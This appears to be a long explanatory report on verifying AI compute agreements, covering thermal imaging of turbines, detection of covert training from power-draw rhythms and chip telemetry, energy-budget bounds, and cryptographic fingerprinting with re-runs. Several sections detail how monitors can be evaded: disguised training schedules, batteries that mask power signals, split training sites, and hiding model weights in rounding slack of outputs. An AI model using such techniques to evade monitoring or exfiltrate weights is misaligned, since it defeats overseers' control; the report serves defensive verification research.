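Thermal cameras can show whether installed equipment is running. Thermal images settled a dispute in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI had installed gas turbines at its Colossus data centre because the grid could not supply enough power. Residents noticed the turbines in summer 2024, and the county health department had no permits on file. In January 2025, xAI applied for permission to run 15. On 9 April, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 from the air, according to the timeline in its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

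The city's mayor, Paul Young, answered that "there are only 15 that are on" and that the rest were in storage (CleanTechnica, 2025). Young attributed the figure to xAI, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. Ordinary photographs could not refute this, so on 24 April the group flew over with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat. xAI could have started 18 more turbines after the mayor spoke, but it had little reason to do so during a public argument about them. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the group threatened legal action in June.

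Together the turbines could generate 421 MW, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. That is enough to power about 200,000 H100s, and an observer relying on grid records would have missed all of this capacity. But the group already knew where to look and could legally fly over an American city. A state can close its airspace or put generators under a roof. The heat also showed only that the turbines were running, not what the computers were doing.

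### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can count the chips in a building without new technology, but they need to know which building to enter. Once inside, they may find dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also describes the American agency that enforces export controls as extremely short of resources. Companies' own visits don't always prevent smuggling either. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person, yet Epoch lists its 2,400 chips among those diverted.

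Insiders can reveal a site that no inspector has heard of. In Iraq, a defector's departure led the government to admit its biological weapons. Suppose each employee who knows about a secret cluster has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of reporting it. With 500 such employees, the chance of at least one report within three years is 78%. With 50, it is 14%. Staff are therefore much less likely to expose a small project, and a state can reduce the odds of a report further by choosing loyal people and watching them. Rewards raise those odds. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

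A finished model can also contain traces of the hardware used to train it. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on the chip's number of processor cores, and parts of that pattern remain after training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found patterns matching Blackwell chips, Nvidia's restricted newer generation, in six models that four Chinese companies released between April and November 2026. The researchers also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Even so, 24 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

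The researchers acknowledge in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that the fingerprints don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The companies may have rented the chips abroad. The method also needs the model's parameters, so it doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps secret.

### Combining weak evidence

Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is hiding a cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents. In the chip balance above, a gap of 400,000 is 2.2 times as likely if the cluster exists as if it doesn't. Suppose satellite images also show an unexplained building with heavy cooling, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and an employee reports a secret project, with a ratio of 4. No single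 piece would raise the probability above 18%, but together they have a ratio of 2.2 × 3 × 4, or about 26, which raises it to 58%.

But if the employee had only seen the same building from the road and guessed its purpose, the report would add almost nothing to the images. The combined ratio would be 6.6, and the probability would be 26%.

Assuming that detection channels fail independently is more dangerous when none of them finds anything, because one deception can defeat several channels. A cluster inside an existing factory with its own generators might escape satellites, grid records and thermal cameras. Suppose an observer uses four channels, each of which detects half of all hidden clusters and never raises a false alarm. If they fail independently, all four miss only 1 cluster in 16, and finding nothing on any of them lowers the probability of a hidden cluster from 30% to 2.6%.

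Now suppose 40% of hidden clusters have a disguise that defeats all four channels, while each channel catches five-sixths of the rest. Each channel tested separately still catches half of all hidden clusters, as before. But the four together now miss 40% of them, and the same clean results lower the suspicion only to 15%. Testing the channels one at a time would not reveal this shared weakness, so the observer has to test them together, against someone who is trying to defeat them all.

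Baker and colleagues describe their six kinds of monitoring as "largely independent", which is more convincing for some pairs than for others. A power sensor and a whistleblower fail for different reasons, but whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same people. Sales records from a foreign manufacturer are especially valuable alongside images of the discloser's territory, since the discloser controls its territory but not the manufacturer's records.

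### Could a large project stay hidden?

MIRI's governance team argues that a large covert project would be hard to hide once governments monitored chip production, data centres and researchers together. It expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The post includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but stresses that nobody knows.

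At the low end of that guess, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could do 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months, and by McCandlish's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. At the high end, 500,000 running at the same speed could do 10²⁷ FLOP in two months. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is already higher than that. China might declare those chips if it joined an agreement, but it would have an obvious reason to leave some out.

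Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could also avoid detection by splitting a training run among many small sites. Each site would work on its own share and periodically exchange updates with the others, which is somewhat less efficient than training at one site. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could be split into 40 sites of 5,000, each using about 10 MW, far below the 100 MW at which Epoch starts to miss data centres. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. At known sites, they suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but cannot take part efficiently in a shared training run.

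Spreading chips across more sites also gives the observer more chances to find one, since every site needs a building, deliveries and staff. If a single large site has a 50% chance of discovery, splitting it into 40 small ones lowers the chance that any is found only if each has less than a 1.7% chance, assuming the discoveries are independent. But finding one site would take away only a fortieth of the project's chips, so the observer would still have to find the rest or make the state give them up. MIRI answers that governments afraid of extinction would demand more intrusive inspections and be willing to destroy AI infrastructure. Its claim that cheating would fail therefore depends heavily on political will, as MIRI acknowledges in the post.

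MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, but better training methods could more than make up for the losses. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year while training became twice as efficient, the stock's useful capacity would still grow by 60% a year. The proposed agreement would therefore restrict research. Chip controls alone would not stop it, because about two-thirds of the recent innovations in one analysis that MIRI cites needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. MIRI suggests watching the researchers instead, and guesses that without the top 500, progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Watching researchers becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, as they had begun to do by late 2026.

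## Testing a declared workload by measuring its power use

An observer can estimate the most computing a discloser could do by counting its chips and buildings, but the count doesn't show what the chips are doing. A data centre declared as serving customers could be training a banned model. Power readings can help test the declaration because every operation uses energy, so the readings give evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing and how much. The observer can take them by clamping its own meter to a supply cable, without trusting the discloser's software.

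According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, traffic between the chips would also reveal training, but outsiders can't observe it because it stays on the internal network. How much power a site draws doesn't reveal what the power is used for, so the observer has to look at how the draw varies from moment to moment.

### Why training has a rhythm

To train a large model, a developer splits each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip computes how the model's parameters should change to fit its share of the data. The chips then exchange results so that they all make the same update. This cycle, called an iteration, then repeats with the next batch.

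Chips draw much more power while computing than while exchanging results. Chips working on the same job also have to wait for the slowest one before continuing, so their power use rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while exchanging results.

During inference, chips' power use doesn't rise and fall together, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work. The combined swing of 10,000 chips is about 100 times that of one chip if they fluctuate independently, and 10,000 times if they are synchronised.

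Ko and Zhu modelled these swings in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) to find out whether they could destabilise electricity grids. In their model, an iteration takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Companies keep real facility measurements private, so Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model to simulate a meter at a data centre. They had to write their own model of inference, which they made deliberately noisy so that training would be harder to pick out. They have not checked the inference model against real readings.

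### Following the rhythm

The rhythm drifts during a real run because one overheating chip or congested network link can slow every iteration for hours. In the simulations, a test that looked for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with more drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method developed for passive sonar that can follow a moving frequency.

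The tracker divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to maximise

score = average over frames of [ln(strength ÷ frame's median strength) − steps moved since the previous frame]

where one step is the gap between neighbouring frequencies. If training makes one frequency 20 times as strong as the median, that frequency adds ln 20, or about 3, to the total. When the rhythm drifts by one step, following it earns 3 − 1 = 2, while staying at the old frequency earns roughly 0. The chosen path therefore bends to follow a real rhythm. In a recording of inference, no slowly changing path stays strong for long.

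Each simulated data centre gave 90% of its AI power to either one large training run or inference, and the rest to small training jobs. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of the large runs at every level of drift. An alarm would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 96. However, the threshold was based on only 200 compliant recordings, two of which triggered an alarm. With so few recordings, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.3% to 3.6%, and the likelihood ratio could be as low as 27.

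The observer needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because each average covers a complete one-second cycle and every reading comes out the same. Meters that filter out fast variation before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings per second.

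Real rhythms may also be slower than the simulated ones. Jensen and colleagues write that power drops at the end of each iteration, every few seconds. In the recording they used to test their equipment, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. The tracker searches only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds. An observer could extend the search to slower cycles by using longer frames, but the reported detection rates don't cover such runs.

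### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways that a discloser who knows exactly how the detector works could hide training. Four make the iterations less regular, one moves their rhythm to another frequency, two change the shape of the rise and fall in power use, and one mixes training with other work. They tried 46 settings, and at 43 of them the detector caught at least 95% of recordings. Irregular timing hid up to 24% of recordings, but at that setting training took 159% longer.

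Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid more than half of the five-minute recordings. This variation should not slow the chips, but the model learns less from the same data. One version hid 55% of the recordings and, in tests on a small model, needed 267% more computation to reach the same quality. Another hid 73% and needed 93% more computation.

The better disguise therefore also has the lower overhead, so a sensible discloser would choose it. When the researchers tuned the training settings to suit it, its overhead fell to 81%. The overhead of hiding is thus near or slightly below the bottom of the reported range of 93% to 267%. It could be lower still, since the researchers tried only a few schedules and a model with 30 million parameters.

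Training runs last for weeks, so an observer can combine many recordings. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculated p, the share of compliant recordings that score at least as high, and turned it into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2√p)

A recording with a p of 1% contributes a factor of 5, and one with a p of 50% contributes 0.71. The observer multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so five recordings in a row at 1% are enough. The factor averages 1 for a compliant discloser. If the recordings are also independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the observer watches.

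Within six hours, this test caught every run that used the more demanding disguise. With the less demanding disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. A run that goes undetected for the first day will probably stay undetected in the following months, because 25 of the 26 runs that escaped produced evidence too weak to build up over time.

The 87% is also an average over rhythms chosen at random. Recordings were hardest to flag in about two-fifths of the range of rhythms. If all the missed recordings were in that part of the range, a discloser who could choose one of those rhythms would go undetected about a third of the time.

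Hiding a workload takes extra computation, which limits what a cheat can achieve even when the hiding works. If it takes 93% more, a discloser with 10²⁶ FLOP of spare capacity can hide only a run that would otherwise need about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 100-day run would take 193 days on the same chips, giving a whistleblower nearly twice as long to come forward.

The added cost can also deter cheating. A hidden run that would otherwise cost $100 million now costs $193 million, so a discloser who values it at $150 million won't attempt it at the monitored site. But if the discloser could do the same training on smuggled chips in an unmonitored building for $120 million, they would do it there instead. The reliability of a clean reading therefore depends partly on how hard it is to cheat somewhere else.

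### How much computation an energy total can hide

The rhythm suggests that training is taking place but doesn't show how much computation was done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tackle that question by treating the meter's total as an energy budget:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + covert operations × energy per covert operation + overhead

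Overhead is the energy used for everything except calculation, such as cooling and current that leaks through idle circuits. The researchers assume that the declared work ran, which an observer would have to confirm by recomputing it.

The energy a chip uses per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how many bits the chip used for each number. For 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. A cheat can run the declared work on values that need little energy, let the observer assume that it needed a lot, and use the difference to power covert work.

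Two limits apply. The energy cap is the number of covert operations that the unexplained energy could pay for:

energy cap = (declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest energy per covert operation

The capacity cap is the number of covert operations the chip could run in the time the declared work leaves free. The meter cannot rule out covert compute up to the smaller of the two caps.

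An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the discloser declares 42% of that, or 131 trillion, an honest run could draw as much as 287 watts, at 2.19 picojoules per operation. The discloser can do the same work at 1.10 picojoules per operation, which takes 144 watts and leaves 143 watts for covert work. Uncertainty about the overhead leaves another 41 watts, for a total of 184. The covert operations that take the least energy use 8-bit numbers and need 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts is enough for about 361 trillion of them per second.

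The chip can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. Using only the 58% of its time that remains free, it could average about 362 trillion per second over the whole period. Both caps therefore come to about 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The next table applies the same formula to other declarations and gives each cap as a multiple of that capacity.

| Share of capacity declared | Energy cap | Capacity cap | Covert compute the meter cannot exclude |
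|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

When a chip is busy, a dishonest discloser can misattribute a lot of energy but has little spare time on the chip. When the chip is idle, the reverse is true. Because the discloser chooses how much work to declare, the observer can rely only on the worst-case figure of 1.16.

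That figure is an upper bound because it combines every advantage a cheat could have, and nobody has shown that one schedule can do so. It is also based on the energy used to multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. To test how much a cheat could hide in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy and did the same declared work. In one pair, the dishonest run also did covert work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. With a meter and a check on the declared number format, the true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

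The lowest figure, 0.059, requires several more conditions, each added to the ones before it.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Covert compute it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by recomputation at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
| Covert work costs at least as much as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
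| The chip was running throughout, which narrows the range of its overhead | 0.059 |

No observer can meet all these conditions today. Energy per operation depends on the chip's speed setting, which a power meter doesn't record, and nobody has a deployable way to check it independently. Without that check, recomputation would lower the worst case only to about 1. The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 relies on an assumption about what the cheat is computing that the observer also can't test. Real covert work probably uses more energy than multiplying zeros, but putting the higher energy figure into the formula without recomputation would still leave about 0.40.

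The study measured individual chips and gives no formula for a whole data centre. For a rough sense of scale, the 25,000 A100s thought to have trained GPT-4 could do about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days at top speed. If the same fractions applied, the hidden amount at 0.41 would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than GPT-4's estimated training compute, and at 0.059 it would be about a fifth of that compute.

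Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the chip itself. An external meter would also count the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would add to the uncertainty about overhead and so raise the bound.

### Measuring closer to the chips

A sensor on a single chip can pick up detail that the combined power use of a whole building obscures. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

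The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, because the update depends more on memory than on calculation. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises. It detected 48% to 88% for the fourth, which changes only a small part of the model and runs inference before and after each update.

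Adding a rule that flags the dip raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers designed the rule after seeing that disguise, and they chose its threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their own recordings. The 48% to 88% is therefore a better guide than the 98% to how well an observer would catch a disguise they hadn't seen before.

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would take 39% to 226% longer. Fooling the facility meter slows training by a similar amount, but the hardest disguise also restricts what the discloser can teach the model.

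Chips also produce their own measurements, called on-chip telemetry, which require no extra equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once per second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference would have about 300 chips flagged at any moment, so an observer would have to look for patterns across many chips.

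Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. Detection was weakest, at 43% to 87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a trick that the new version had not been trained on. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several chips, because the links between the chips gave it more evidence. This is encouraging, since frontier training needs many chips.

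All these rates depend on the readings being genuine. If the discloser owns the machines, its software can report false numbers or replay a recording of permitted work, in which case the classifier's accuracy doesn't matter. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for hardware that protects and signs the readings. Telemetry is more useful to a cloud company that wants to check its customers, because the customers don't control the underlying system.

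The three methods described so far detect training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a method for detecting anything that differs from the declared work. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it served a small model or sat idle, and built a detector from those recordings alone. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is still uncertain.

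The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. In one test these included only one kind of declared work, and the monitor raised an alarm during almost all of the chip's idle time, which is an obvious fault. But when Kimpson added idle recordings only to the data used to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms at all and missed all 188 episodes. A discloser could cause a similar failure by secretly training while the observer makes the reference recordings.

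An observer can test a monitor that has raised no alarms by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This test exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The test does not catch every failure, since some corrupted references made the monitor miss disguised training while it still flagged ordinary training. The known training therefore has to resemble the disguised training the observer is worried about.

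| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for a whole data centre | Simulated power | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute recordings; 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine kinds of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
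| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | One H200 | 100% detected | At least 99.9%, but without the disguise that did best in the two studies above |

Closer measurement also exposes more of the discloser's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a model's structure and even its parameters from physical signals. An honest company might therefore refuse a probe on every chip but accept a meter that takes infrequent readings of the whole building's power use.

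### Innocent loads, batteries and missing data

The facility meter's 1% false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of inference that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. They also tested three classifiers on five simulated loads that train no model, including a repetitive non-AI calculation and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

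If 10% of compliant data centres ran such loads, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm would fall from 96 to about 9. An alarm would then raise the observer's suspicion from 5% to only 32%. The observer could list the frequencies that each site's innocent workloads produce, but a discloser who knew the list could train at one of them. Following up an alarm with a close-range probe may work better, since repetitive inference lacks the dip that accompanies a parameter update.

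Energy storage causes the opposite problem, because it can hide the rhythm completely. A battery or capacitor between the chips and the meter can supply power while the chips calculate and recharge while they communicate. In Jensen and colleagues' prototype, the power used by the simulated rack (a cabinet of servers) fell by 80% almost at once, while the power drawn from the supply changed gradually over tens of seconds. A meter on the supply side would therefore barely register a one-second rhythm.

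Storage for this purpose doesn't have to hold much energy. If the earlier job that alternates between 35 MW and 7 MW computes for two-thirds of each one-second cycle, flattening its load would take about 1.7 kilowatt-hours of storage, far less than an electric car's battery holds. The expensive part is equipment that can absorb up to about 19 MW and switch between charging and discharging every second.

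Honest companies have good reasons to install such equipment. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid connection requirements that limit how much a data centre's power may oscillate. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews ways to comply, from capacitors beside the chips to an Nvidia "power burner" mode that eases the drop in power when a job ends. Energy storage is therefore almost no evidence of cheating, but it makes a clean reading from the building's supply much less informative.

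In the simulations, smoothing out half of the signal around the training rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points, while smoothing out 90% or more cut it to between 45% and 63% in the worst cases. The observer can also put a meter between the energy storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the storage is inside the racks, the observer needs access to them.

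Measurements from a real data centre could raise or lower most of the facility meter's detection rates. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record large training jobs with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware. Some companies already have suitable sensors. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Engineers there rely on sensors in the electrical panels that feed groups of racks, because readings from the racks' own power supplies are consistently too high. A company could publish readings from such panels, labelled with the work the chips were doing. Observers would still need to witness that work before using the readings as a reference, because a detector that learned from a mislabelled training run could miss real ones.

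## Checking declared computation by running it again

A power meter cannot confirm that the chips did the work the discloser declared, so Kimpson and colleagues had to assume that they did. An observer can test that assumption by recomputation, which means running a sample of the declared work again and comparing the results. The observer needs records of the original work to do this, and the discloser keeps those records. If the discloser could wait to see which records the observer wanted, it could write false ones to match its declaration.

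### Publishing a fingerprint first

A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The discloser runs its records through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of digits called a fingerprint. It gives the observer the fingerprint immediately. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. When the discloser later hands over the file, the observer computes its fingerprint and compares the two. If they differ, the file is not the one the discloser committed to.

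The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file unless the file is short enough to guess. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If a fingerprint covered a single token, an observer could fingerprint all 200,000 and find the match. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they recommend that each fingerprint cover at least ten.

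If a discloser commits to a false log, the log will still match its fingerprint. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing private models, therefore uses the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the recorded data, and a re-run to check that the computation was right.

### From the cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes a way to combine the two checks for use between rival states such as the United States and China. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, calls the design a working draft published to attract criticism.

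Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre. The question and the answer pass through a network tap, a device that reads all the traffic on a cable. The tap fingerprints successive stretches of traffic without interpreting them, and sends only the fingerprints to the observer. The observer supplies the tap and relies on it to record everything. The discloser doesn't have to trust the tap, because a glass splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the discloser a copy of whatever it sends. The discloser computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic and would notice if the tap sent anything else.

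The tap could still hide stolen data in the exact timing of its light pulses, so the discloser's equipment retransmits the signal with new timing. The observer has no reason to trust that equipment, so another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the observer's device, which compares it with the original.

The discloser stores the traffic and a list of what each stretch contained. The observer doesn't have to trust the list, because the audit will test it. Later, the observer picks fingerprints at random and sends its choices over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the discloser's data centre. The discloser must then supply the matching traffic, the model and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.

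The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the discloser, one by the observer and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the fingerprints, reruns the work and tests whether the work complied with the agreement. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both sides see it. If the clusters find no problem, the verdict can consist of only the fingerprints they checked.

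Both sides have to trust the splitters and the building. A splitter is easy to inspect because it can be as simple as fused glass fibres, with no electronics. The building is harder to check because guards, cameras and inspections have to rule out unrecorded cables and radio links in a place that the discloser owns.

If the discloser cannot produce traffic that matches a fingerprint, it fails the audit outright. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different result, the record may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate, as they do if the clusters disagree. Cankaya leaves the rules for investigations to negotiators, but deterrence depends on those rules, because a discloser that could blame every mismatch on a malfunction would have little to fear. The agreement would also soon collapse if the observer treated every malfunction as cheating.

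### Chips that the other side made

Critics can object, with good reason, that neither state will trust the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

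Cankaya replies that the two sides don't need a chip they both trust if each trusts its own and they compare results. If the discloser rigged its cluster to approve a false record, the observer's cluster would produce a different result. The observer might rig its own cluster to steal the model, but nothing leaves the room unless it matches the output of the discloser's cluster. The comparison fails only if every cluster has the same flaw, so the clusters need different suppliers and software.

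A state's own chips may be too slow to re-run a large model. In that case, a small, simple computer that the state trusts can send the work to fast chips that it doesn't trust, without giving them the result that the discloser declared. A sabotaged chip then can't copy that result. It could still respond to a prearranged signal in the input by computing the same false result as the discloser, which is another reason to use chips from unrelated suppliers.

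A small leak also remains. The observer could set its cluster to disagree on purpose, and the missing verdict would reveal one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the model. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take eight trillion false alarms, so an agreed limit on unexplained faults would prevent theft on that scale. On balance, the reply seems to answer the objection about chips, but only by making the agreement depend more heavily on guarding the room.

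### How many re-runs are enough

The formula for finding fake servers in a warehouse also applies to false records. If re-running a false record always exposes it, re-running about 3/p randomly chosen records gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, where p is the share of records that are false. That is about 300 re-runs if 1% of the records are false, 3,000 if 0.1% are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are false.

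Re-running a few thousand requests takes little compute. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process each one, so 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each need about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do this in under three hours.

However, the samples have to be independent. Data centres process requests in batches, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reaches 3,200 requests by drawing 50 batches of 64. The paper gives this sample a 96% chance of catching a discloser who falsifies 0.1% of records. That is correct if the false records are scattered. If the discloser falsifies whole batches, the observer effectively has only 50 samples, and the chance falls to 5%. An observer should therefore draw each request from a different batch.

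An observer can detect a large violation by re-running a small sample of the declared computation. A banned run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8% of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year at 40% of top speed. If the discloser had recorded the run as ordinary customer work, and the observer sampled in proportion to computation, fewer than 40 re-runs would give a 95% chance of exposing it.

But a discloser could also do all the work it declared and fit the banned run in between. Every record would then be true, so re-running the declared work would not reveal the banned run. The observer would have to rely on the upper limit on the chips' total computation, and the earlier estimate for a site of this size was so loose that three such runs could go undetected.

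### Why honest re-runs can differ

Computers round off numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch. Re-running an honestly declared computation on a different set-up can therefore give slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different word in the model's output.

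*DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test that an observer can use to distinguish harmless rounding differences from a real change, such as a different model or different settings. But any variation the test tolerates lets the discloser encode a hidden message in its choice among the outputs that the observer would accept. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured the legitimate variation in models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 0.1 bit per token remains available for hidden messages.

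The slack adds up quickly in a large data centre. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, it comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and that the discloser controls every answer. A discloser could train a banned model inside the monitored site and then use the slack to smuggle it out in ordinary-looking replies.

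Exact re-runs would remove this slack. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results by keeping the chip type, the model's exact parameters, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size the same. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly during inference, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In one comparison, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

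Some software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so even two runs on the same machine can differ. Cankaya found this in only a few inference programs, all of them for compressed models. The problem is more common in training, which Cankaya did not test. Developers can use training software that always adds in the same order, and an agreement could require them to.

### Snapshots, traffic and proofs

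Researchers have proposed three main ways to connect a discloser's records to what its machines did.

| Method | What a clean result shows | What it can miss on declared machines |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of training runs | The declared training history leads to the model found on a sampled chip | A run with a forged history |
| Fingerprints of all traffic, with re-runs | Declared work explains what entered and left the site | Secret work whose results stay inside or leak out slowly |
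| Zero-knowledge proofs | A committed model produced a given output, or a given training step was correct | Any computation that the discloser doesn't have to prove |

None of them detects work on machines that nobody declared, so the observer still has to search for hidden chips and sites.

The idea of taking snapshots comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At random moments, software built into each chip would take a snapshot by fingerprinting the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the discloser would have to produce a training history that leads to each snapshot, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the observer would instead start from one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next and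 check that the result is close to it.

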